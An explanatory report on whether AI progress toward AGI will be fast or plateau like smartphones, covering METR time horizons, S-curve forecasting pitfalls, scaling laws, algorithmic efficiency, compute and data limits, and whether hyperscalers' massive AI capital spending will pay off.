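# Fast or slow progress toward AGI, and what happens if the investment does not pay

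## What do a fast and a slow trajectory mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals, known as frontier laboratories, train the most capable AI models. These laboratories and their cloud providers spend enormous sums on chips, buildings and electricity.

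People often treat two questions about the effort to build AGI as one. The first is whether AI will keep advancing steeply until it reaches AGI or settle into small yearly gains, as mobile phones did. The second is whether the people who paid for the chips will get their money back with a fair return. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. Some investors could be ruined even if AI reaches AGI, and a technology that barely improves can earn good money for decades.

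### What counts as AGI

Forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive often define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills.

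A survey they cite illustrates how much the forecast date depends on the definition. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labor", it was 2116.

That 69-year gap seems odd, since a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain part of it by reading the second target as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But they also report that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so some of the gap probably comes from the phrasing.

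### How laboratories build a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a computer feeds it a vast amount of text, has it predict the next fragment, and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can write prose and code and recall much of what was in the text.

Compute is the calculation needed to train an AI model and to run the finished model when it answers a question (inference). It is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The report's central argument is that compute drives progress, and that better algorithms matter mainly because they let laboratories use more compute. Researchers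 have also fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's error to its size, training compute and training data.

Reinforcement learning comes after the text prediction. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. This works best when a computer can do the scoring, since it can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the right one millions of times. It's much harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example.

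Epoch AI found the same unevenness when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. The metrics that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Much of the dispute over trajectories is about whether skill at tasks like these, where answers can be checked, carries over to other tasks.

### How researchers measure capability

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the humans took.

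The curve gives the chance of success as P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)), where t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are estimated from the data. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%, where log t = a/b. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. Agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The number also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human in the comparison resembles a new hire who knows nothing of the project, and that the tasks are tidier than most real work.

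Success at the horizon is also uneven across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons can be far shorter outside software, and METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen.

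*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements with much longer tasks, including some that call for judgment. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

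The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, so that people can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

Neither measure has steps of equal size. A rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 21. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability works like that, so whether a curve shows fast or slow progress depends partly on what its maker chose to measure.

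Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. So even if the horizon on METR's chart doubles steadily, the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete could be rising unevenly.

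### The two trajectories

On a fast trajectory, AI capability keeps growing at the recent rate or faster, and AGI arrives within a few years. On a slow trajectory, capability still grows, but the gains shrink or take longer to arrive, so AGI is decades away or has no foreseeable date. A plateau is a period on a slow trajectory when each new model is only slightly better than the last.

People who expect a plateau often picture an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, steepens, and then levels off toward a ceiling. METR considered fitting an S-curve to its data but decided against it, partly because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve also looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would change the estimated ceiling enormously. For the same reason, one would expect to see smooth exponential growth both on the fast trajectory and in the years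 before a plateau.

The forecasts of fastest progress depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects this loop to produce an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The magazine adds that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested. Even without an explosion, the recent rate of progress would be enough for the fast trajectory if it held.

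### Capability, adoption and profit

What the best models can do is one curve. How widely people use them is another, and what investors earn is a third.

AI's capabilities can grow faster than its use. Sarma and colleagues note that US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before manufacturing as a whole became more productive, though they doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but having many users does not mean that AI is doing much difficult work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

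Adoption can also rise while capability stays the same, as when an insurer starts using last year's model to sort its claims.

Profit is the hardest of the three to interpret. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in the third quarter of 2026, to $46 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In the same quarter, Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after paying for new equipment and buildings, was minus $33.5 billion, and its shares fell by 7%.

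A company can have negative cash flow and still report a profit, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Google, for instance, assumes that its servers last six years. Reported profits can therefore look excellent during a building boom, while companies keep recording the costs long after they spend the money. It will take years to learn whether the equipment paid for itself.

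Better models do not necessarily help investors, either. If several laboratories sell models of similar quality, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the benefit. Conversely, a company could widen its margins by making a model cheaper to run, even if the model got no smarter. Meta says its Muse model is very expensive to run and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

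### What economic failure would look like

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which here means chips, data centres and power supply. Most of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds are smaller companies that rent out AI computing capacity, often built with borrowed money.

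Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold about $60 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers in its latest quarter and $47.5 billion to AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses, according to the German share-news site Aktiencheck in *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*.

AI companies often report revenue as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion. If it was growing quickly, it took in far less than that over the past twelve months, and it may take in more or less over the next twelve.

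Economic failure means that those who paid for the chips, data centres and training do not earn back what they spent plus the cost of capital. By this definition, an investor who puts in $100 billion and gets exactly $100 billion back six years later has failed, because the money could have earned interest elsewhere.

The investment can fail at three levels of severity. The mildest is poor returns, where the data centres run and customers pay, but too little. Shareholders are disappointed, but nobody goes bankrupt.

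Write-downs and defaults are worse. In a write-down, a company admits in its accounts that its assets are worth less than it had recorded, and in a default, a borrower misses its payments. Debt makes these outcomes more likely because lenders expect payment on schedule however slowly revenue grows. Five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Long contracts have a similar effect, and Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

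The most serious grade is a halt in new funding, when investors refuse to finance the next round of chips and training. This affects capability most directly, because growth in compute needs growing investment. Epoch AI's forecasters count a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for AI to depart from its trend, and Sarma and colleagues name tighter credit as one possible cause of a new "AI winter", a long lull in research progress. The grades don't have to occur in order. Frightened investors could stop funding before anyone has defaulted, and a company can write down billions and keep building.

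Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, according to company guidance added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers' capex could reach up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they would have available for it, according to LaC News24. The companies would need a great deal of new revenue to recover this spending, and it is unclear whether AI that improves only slowly could bring that in before the chips wear out.

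## Could AI improve only a little each year, as mobile phones do?

People who expect slow progress often start by comparing AI to the mobile phone. In the Guardian column *My new iPhone symbolises stagnation, not innovation*, Naughton (2024) described replacing a five-year-old iPhone 11 with an iPhone 15. The new phone was very expensive, and although it had a faster chip and a significantly better camera, he took it as a sign that phones had stagnated. He predicted that AI would also follow an S-curve, growing steeply and then levelling off.

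The phone comparison came back in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, suggested in a New Yorker essay, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, that AI tools might make only gradual advances over the next few years. He compared GPT-5 to a phone in a summary of the same title on his own site. An early reviewer had called GPT-5 hard to complain about, which Newport thought was the kind of thing people say about an iPhone 16, not about a technology that defines a generation.

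### What levelled off in phones

The first iPhone had no apps, video or 3G, so early improvements filled obvious gaps (Griffin, 2024, *Hold the Phone*). *Smartphone innovation is dead and that's fine* describes roughly a decade of large gains in hardware and battery life, which gave people reasons to upgrade often. Phones then settled into the shape of a flat slab of glass, cameras became good enough for most people, and each model resembled the last. As early as 2017, *The end of smartphone innovation*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described Apple's coming redesign as "just" another iPhone.

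Buyers responded by keeping their phones longer. British phone sales fell from almost 30 million in 2013 to 13.4 million, according to The Guardian's *Why you won’t be lining up for the new iPhone 16*, and some people now keep a phone for five years.

Phone chips have kept getting faster, and mobile networks carry many times the data they carried ten years ago. In the post *Has phone world plateaued?* (2024), a phone enthusiast says he thinks specifications are improving as quickly as ever. But he also says he might take days or weeks to notice if someone swapped his iPhone for a model two years older with all his apps and data on it.

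So phones stopped improving much in the ways their owners cared about, although engineers kept improving them in other ways. Slashdot's *The End of the iPhone Upgrade?* quotes a columnist who sees not needing a new iPhone as a sign of the product's success.

AI could level off in this way too. Models might stop improving, or they might improve in ways that most users have no use for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe probably can't tell this year's model from last year's. *An AI Plateau?* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025) reports that after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said models had "already saturated the chat use case". His remark is about demand for better chat and doesn't settle how much models can improve at other things.

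### Why early growth hides the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. If capability starts at 1, it can be written as

x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−t))

where t is time in years, x is capability as a multiple of its starting level, and K is the ceiling. At the start, e^(−t) is 1, so x = K/K = 1. In the early years (K − 1)e^(−t) is much larger than 1, and x is close to e^t, which means that capability multiplies by about 2.7 each year. Much later e^(−t) is close to zero and x settles at K.

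With a ceiling of 100, x at year 2 is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.135), or about 6.9, since e^(−2) is about 0.135. With a ceiling of 1,000, x is about 7.3.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

Although one curve's ceiling is ten times as high as the other's, the curves differ by only 6% at year 2, and nobody measures AI capability precisely enough to detect that. The difference is plain by year 6, because the lower curve passed its midpoint at about year 4.6 and the higher one doesn't reach its midpoint until year 6.9. Gains shrink quickly after the midpoint. The lower curve rises by 20 in its sixth year, 11 in its seventh and 5 in its eighth, and phone buyers would recognise this pattern of shrinking yearly improvements.

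*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses the equation for an S-curve, y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, to explain why the curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Here k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, so early data contain plenty of information about k and hardly any about L.

The ceiling of a real process can be even harder to estimate, since it need not follow a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements would not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

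People who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to predict a slowdown too early, soon after the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, a little over a year later, the true figure was at least ten times as high. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), fitting software contributes to the problem because it flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow.

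Something similar seems to have happened with AI. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so by their fit, growth had already begun to slow.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's midpoint, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5's time horizon, its ceiling was less than twice that horizon, or under about four and a half hours. The best models now finish week-long tasks, which are far longer than that, though the comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

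The scale may have caused part of the problem. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. On their scale, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, whose horizon Fithian gives as 4 minutes. The few most recent models therefore largely determine the shape of the fitted curve.

They called continued exponential growth plausible and didn't claim to have proved a plateau. They wanted to show how fragile any forecast from these data is. That seems mathematically right to me, and the same caution applies equally to forecasts that extend the exponential.

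### Why present methods might level off

The curve does not settle the question, so sceptics argue from how the models work. One argument is that laboratories have used up the easy gains. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large advances, and both came mostly from bigger models and more training text. By late 2024, laboratories using that approach were disappointed with the results. Newport recounts that OpenAI had high hopes for a model code-named Orion, but it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Elon Musk's company xAI then trained Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, many times the computing power that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, but Grok 3 did not outperform its rivals by much.

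The labs turned to post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on text. They used reinforcement learning and let models spend longer working through hard questions. Newport compares this to tuning a car, and doubts that any amount of tuning can turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He thinks the gains are real but narrow, and mostly in programming.

Thane Ruthenis gives a more detailed version in *A Bear Case* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He expects reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for particular tasks but to generalise poorly beyond subjects where a computer can check the answer. He thinks a model is competent only at problems whose solutions appeared in its training and at close variations on them. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but he thinks language models often cannot.

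A second argument is that present models lack certain abilities, and the one cited most often is continual learning. A new employee can learn from a mistake and avoid it the next month, but a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can reread notes from earlier work, which helps, but much less than having learned the job would.

Companies now build practice environments that teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is probably not close if they won't. But a laboratory might sensibly sell Excel skills now while it works on models that can learn on the job, so the spending may be weaker evidence that AGI is far off than he suggests.

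Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and he also listed continual learning among the missing capabilities. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because he doubts that text can teach a machine how the physical world behaves.

The other common complaint is that AI is unreliable, but the arithmetic partly favours the optimists. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n, which falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement on a single-step test can make the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues found in a 2025 paper, summarised by Ge and colleagues, that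 shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in task length.

The calculation assumes that step 600 is no harder than step 6. Ruthenis thinks it is harder, because the agent has to keep track of everything it has built so far, and he points to software agents that break down once a program becomes complicated enough. He doesn't settle whether practice on many different tasks teaches a model to stay on course in general or only adds separate skills. A commenter also objected that the observations Ruthenis would accept as proof against him were nearly AGI themselves, which would make his view hard to test until AGI was close.

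Few of these sceptics expect a permanent plateau. Ruthenis guesses that the missing ideas will take 5 to 15 years. Patel says he is "explosively bullish" about the long term. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised the scaling of language models since 2022, told Newport that new techniques could make AGI possible as early as the 2030s.

### Where the comparison with phones breaks down

AI could improve faster than phones do because an AI model, unlike a phone, may help to design its successor. If it does so well enough, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the speed of this process one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast.

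Sceptics can reply that faster research raises the S-curve's growth rate k, but if the ceiling L stays the same, the plateau only arrives sooner. The feedback loop prevents a plateau only if automated researchers find methods that raise the ceiling. Phones offer a small precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design the chips for better computers, and phones still levelled off.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An automated laboratory could become very good at raising scores that a computer can calculate but remain mediocre at work that nobody knows how to score. This worry seems strongest for the missing abilities above, which are hard to score.

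New methods can also start a new S-curve before the old one flattens. Ge and colleagues model this by treating capability as a product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In their fit, the base model's curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, just after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, and growth in reasoning kept overall capability rising.

They also prove that while any number k of such parts are all in their early phase, the product multiplies by e^k in a unit of time, because each part multiplies by e. When one part levels off, the product multiplies by only e^(k−1), and it loses another factor of e each time another part levels off. Growth therefore looks roughly exponential for a long time while its rate falls in stages. It stops after the last part levels off, and keeping the rate up requires new parts.

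They estimated that the midpoint for reasoning would come in June 2026. Up to July, the two-part model stays close to METR's older exponential, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate would have reached only about seven hours by July, so both projections now look too low. Either reasoning had further to go than they estimated, or laboratories have added something else.

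Sceptics reply that nobody can schedule a breakthrough. American oil production, for example, peaked in 1970, about when the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in 1956. It did not pass that record until 2018, after drillers had learned to extract oil from shale, which started a new curve. Phone makers have tried folding screens but have not yet repeated the effect of the first smartphones. AI research has far more people and money than shale drilling had in the 1970s, which is a reason to expect shorter gaps between breakthroughs but does not guarantee them.

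The third difference is demand. A phone has to fit in a hand, and its camera gains little from resolution that the eye cannot see. Demand for mental work has no such obvious limit. A company that can give an AI system a week of programming would usually prefer to give it a month's worth, and a hospital would pay for better diagnoses long after its staff stopped noticing improvements in the chatbot's writing.

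But wanting a better product doesn't make it possible, as the demand for longer battery life shows. Many uses may also stop benefiting from better models, one at a time, as Altman suggested chat had. Marcus told Newport in 2025 that he did not hear many companies say that year's models were much more useful than the previous year's, although the models scored higher on benchmarks. Of the three differences, this one is the least informative about capability and more relevant to whether companies would keep paying for improvement. Even a plateau need not ruin them, since phones stayed profitable after their improvement slowed.

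### What happened after earlier plateau claims

In November 2024 The Information reported on Orion's disappointing results, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to one of "wonder and discovery". This judgment may well have been correct about making models bigger and training them on more text. But it was already out of date about AI progress in general, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier.

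GPT-5 had a worse reception. Newport reports that Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back. *GPT-5*, a University of Edinburgh article from the week of the release, noted that the model couldn't learn from experience and scored 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, slightly below the 44% that xAI reported for Grok 4. The main novelty seemed to be a router that sets how much effort goes into each question. The article suggested that this might be an admission that language models could not improve much further.

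These observations were mostly accurate but a poor guide to the rate of progress. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published on launch day, described the model as level with its competitors on several benchmarks and "not a knockout". This comparison shows that OpenAI's lead was small, but it is weak evidence of how fast the whole field was moving.

Frequent releases also make fast progress look incremental. Users compared GPT-5 with models that OpenAI had released only months before. Its time horizon was 34 times longer than that of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Anyone who had skipped the models in between would have seen a much bigger change, just as Naughton noticed a better camera after five years with the same phone.

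The horizon has grown many times over since GPT-5, so the suggestion that AI might not get much better for a while has proved wrong for the work METR tests. Newport's narrower claim, that the gains were concentrated in a few areas, has held up better and fits the unevenness that Epoch AI found. Newport himself had expected programming to change dramatically.

Ruthenis has a mixed record as well. He expected rival views to have lost their plausibility by the end of 2025, but they had not. He also thought AI would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by that date. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. This doesn't refute him, since he expected progress where a computer can check the answer. But he also wrote that if AI solved all of mathematics, his other predictions might fail too, and that possibility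 now looks less remote than it did then.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander collects other slowdowns that forecasters announced too soon. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters underestimated solar power year after year. He accepts that all exponential growth ends, but argues that pointing this out is not useful unless you can also say when it will end.

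The complaint is fair, but the next warning could be right even though earlier ones were wrong. Both verdicts on AI proved wrong after laboratories found another method to scale and had the money to do it. Progress could still plateau if they ran short of new methods or money.

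## What does more spending buy, and how long can it keep growing?

A laboratory with more money can buy or rent more chips and run them for weeks or months to train a model. The extra computation lowers the model's error, which usually makes the model more useful. Researchers can measure the early steps of this process fairly well, but it is much harder to predict how much more useful a model will become as its error falls.

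### From money to compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and most of the remaining growth comes from better chips. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Together, the two rates multiply to 5.2, which roughly accounts for the fivefold growth.

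The 49% is an average over very uneven years, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures rely on the peak speeds in chip makers' specifications, and real programs can run much slower.

Spending therefore matters more than chip design, and it mostly pays for more chips running at once. Longer training runs can't add much, because a lab that took two years over one run would probably finish behind a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms.

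The supply of chips also limits how long training can grow this fast. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. If training runs grow fivefold a year, each run's share of that capacity will more than double annually, and one run would need all of it in just under five years. Laboratories also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the growth of training runs has to slow towards that of the chip supply before then.

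The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in volume.

### From compute to error

The usual form of a scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the model's average error when it predicts the next fragment of text and C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training would tell a model for certain what a novelist will name the next character. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error. Researchers estimate the constants A and α by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve.

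Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible error requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. If compute grows fivefold each year, that takes between eight and nine years.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on the subject, describes these returns as extremely poor in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He accepts that the gains have been steady, but argues that they come from exponential growth in inputs, which cannot continue forever.

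Unlike the S-curve that sceptics expect, a scaling law has no date or level at which improvement stops. The reducible error keeps shrinking as long as compute keeps multiplying. Improvement would plateau when the next tenfold increase in compute became too expensive for anyone to fund.

### From error to useful ability

An 11% cut in reducible error from ten times the compute can include much larger gains on some kinds of text, because L is an average over all of them and most fragments are easy. A model that already knows how to finish "the capital of France is" has nothing left to gain on that fragment. The improvement can be mainly on rare and difficult fragments, which may be the ones that matter in a proof or a program. If those fragments accounted for a fifth of the reducible error and the whole 11% cut came from them, their reducible error would fall by more than half.

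Small gains in accuracy compound over a long task, but this explains less than it seems to. If an agent were 99% accurate per step and ten times the compute cut its error rate by 11%, the length of task it completes half the time would rise by only 13%, from 69 steps to about 78.

Time horizons have grown much faster than that. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and found that a tenfold increase in compute came with a roughly tenfold increase in the time horizon of its models. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning must explain part of the difference, but nobody has a formula that derives the horizon from L.

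Benchmarks are a rough substitute. Epoch AI reports that scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, recently rose by about 14% for each tenfold increase in training compute. But compute explained only 45% of the variation in scores between models. It is also impossible to extrapolate from models that score no better than chance, because their scores show no trend.

Mathematics shows how quickly this can change. *AI in 2030* gave proving a substantial new theorem unaided as an example of something that scaling had barely improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that by August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Contributing to research is not the same as proving a theorem unaided, but a forecaster who had looked only at the older results would have had little warning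 of this change.

### How much better algorithms add

Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If a method needs a third of the compute that last year's did, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Multiplying this gain by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in "effective compute". If actual compute also grew fivefold that year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold.

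Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study.
- Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5 times a year.
- An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute. The results range from two to 400 times, with a median of about ten times a year. The researchers had little data and considered the method quite unreliable.

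*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found smaller gains. The individual improvements it identified combine to about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The difference looks smaller when the totals are converted to annual rates, which are about 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold.

The more important finding is that a single change, from the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, at the amounts of compute that laboratories used in 2023. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and the transformer is the design behind today's language models. Most of the remaining gains came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on.

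These methods help large models much more than small ones. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have given in the same time. Some of the progress credited to better algorithms therefore comes from using more compute, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing.

### The case for growth until 2030

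Laboratories can now use extra compute in four main ways. They can train a larger base model, give a model more reinforcement learning, run it for longer on each question, or use it as an agent that works with tools over many steps. When one of these stops producing good results, they can move their spending to another, as they did when larger base models fell short of expectations in 2024.

*AI in 2030* is the most detailed argument that the inputs can keep growing. In it, Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when the report was written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 3,000 times. Both figures are extrapolations, and most of the gap comes from the assumed growth rate. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 1,024, and fivefold growth multiplies it by 3,125.

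A training run of this size would take about 10^29 FLOP. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, so the 2030 run would be 200 times as large. The chips and data centres for it would cost around $200 billion.

Text is the input most likely to run short. People have published between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and laboratories could use up the public supply of text before 2030, possibly before 2027. Epoch AI thinks images, audio and video could expand the supply of training data tenfold or more, although models have learned less from them so far.

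Laboratories can also have models generate training data. To teach its R1 model to reason, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions more. This eases the shortage of data mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Epoch AI argues that a trend that has lasted since 2010 should continue unless there is a clear obstacle, and it found none before 2030. That seems a reasonable default, but the forecast holds only if investment keeps growing, which Epoch AI calls a key uncertainty. Several moderate obstacles could also combine to slow growth, even if none could do so alone.

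### What happens when funding stops growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes the best-known case for a slowdown. He starts with laboratories' training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 of the faster H100s. For 2026, he expected a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. Computing power would have grown about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

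The cost of a training system was growing 2.35-fold a year. On that trend, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he thought would require AI to have become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, spending would level off and compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. He calculated that training compute would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

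The number of years an increase takes is the logarithm of the total growth factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growing 10,000-fold at five times a year takes ln 10,000 / ln 5, or 5.7 years.

| Growth per year | Years to grow 10,000-fold | What grows at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5.7 | Training compute since 2020 |
| 2.5× | 10 | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter |
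| 1.49× | 23 | Chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI's estimate |
| 1.4× | 27 | Chip performance per dollar, Nesov's estimate |

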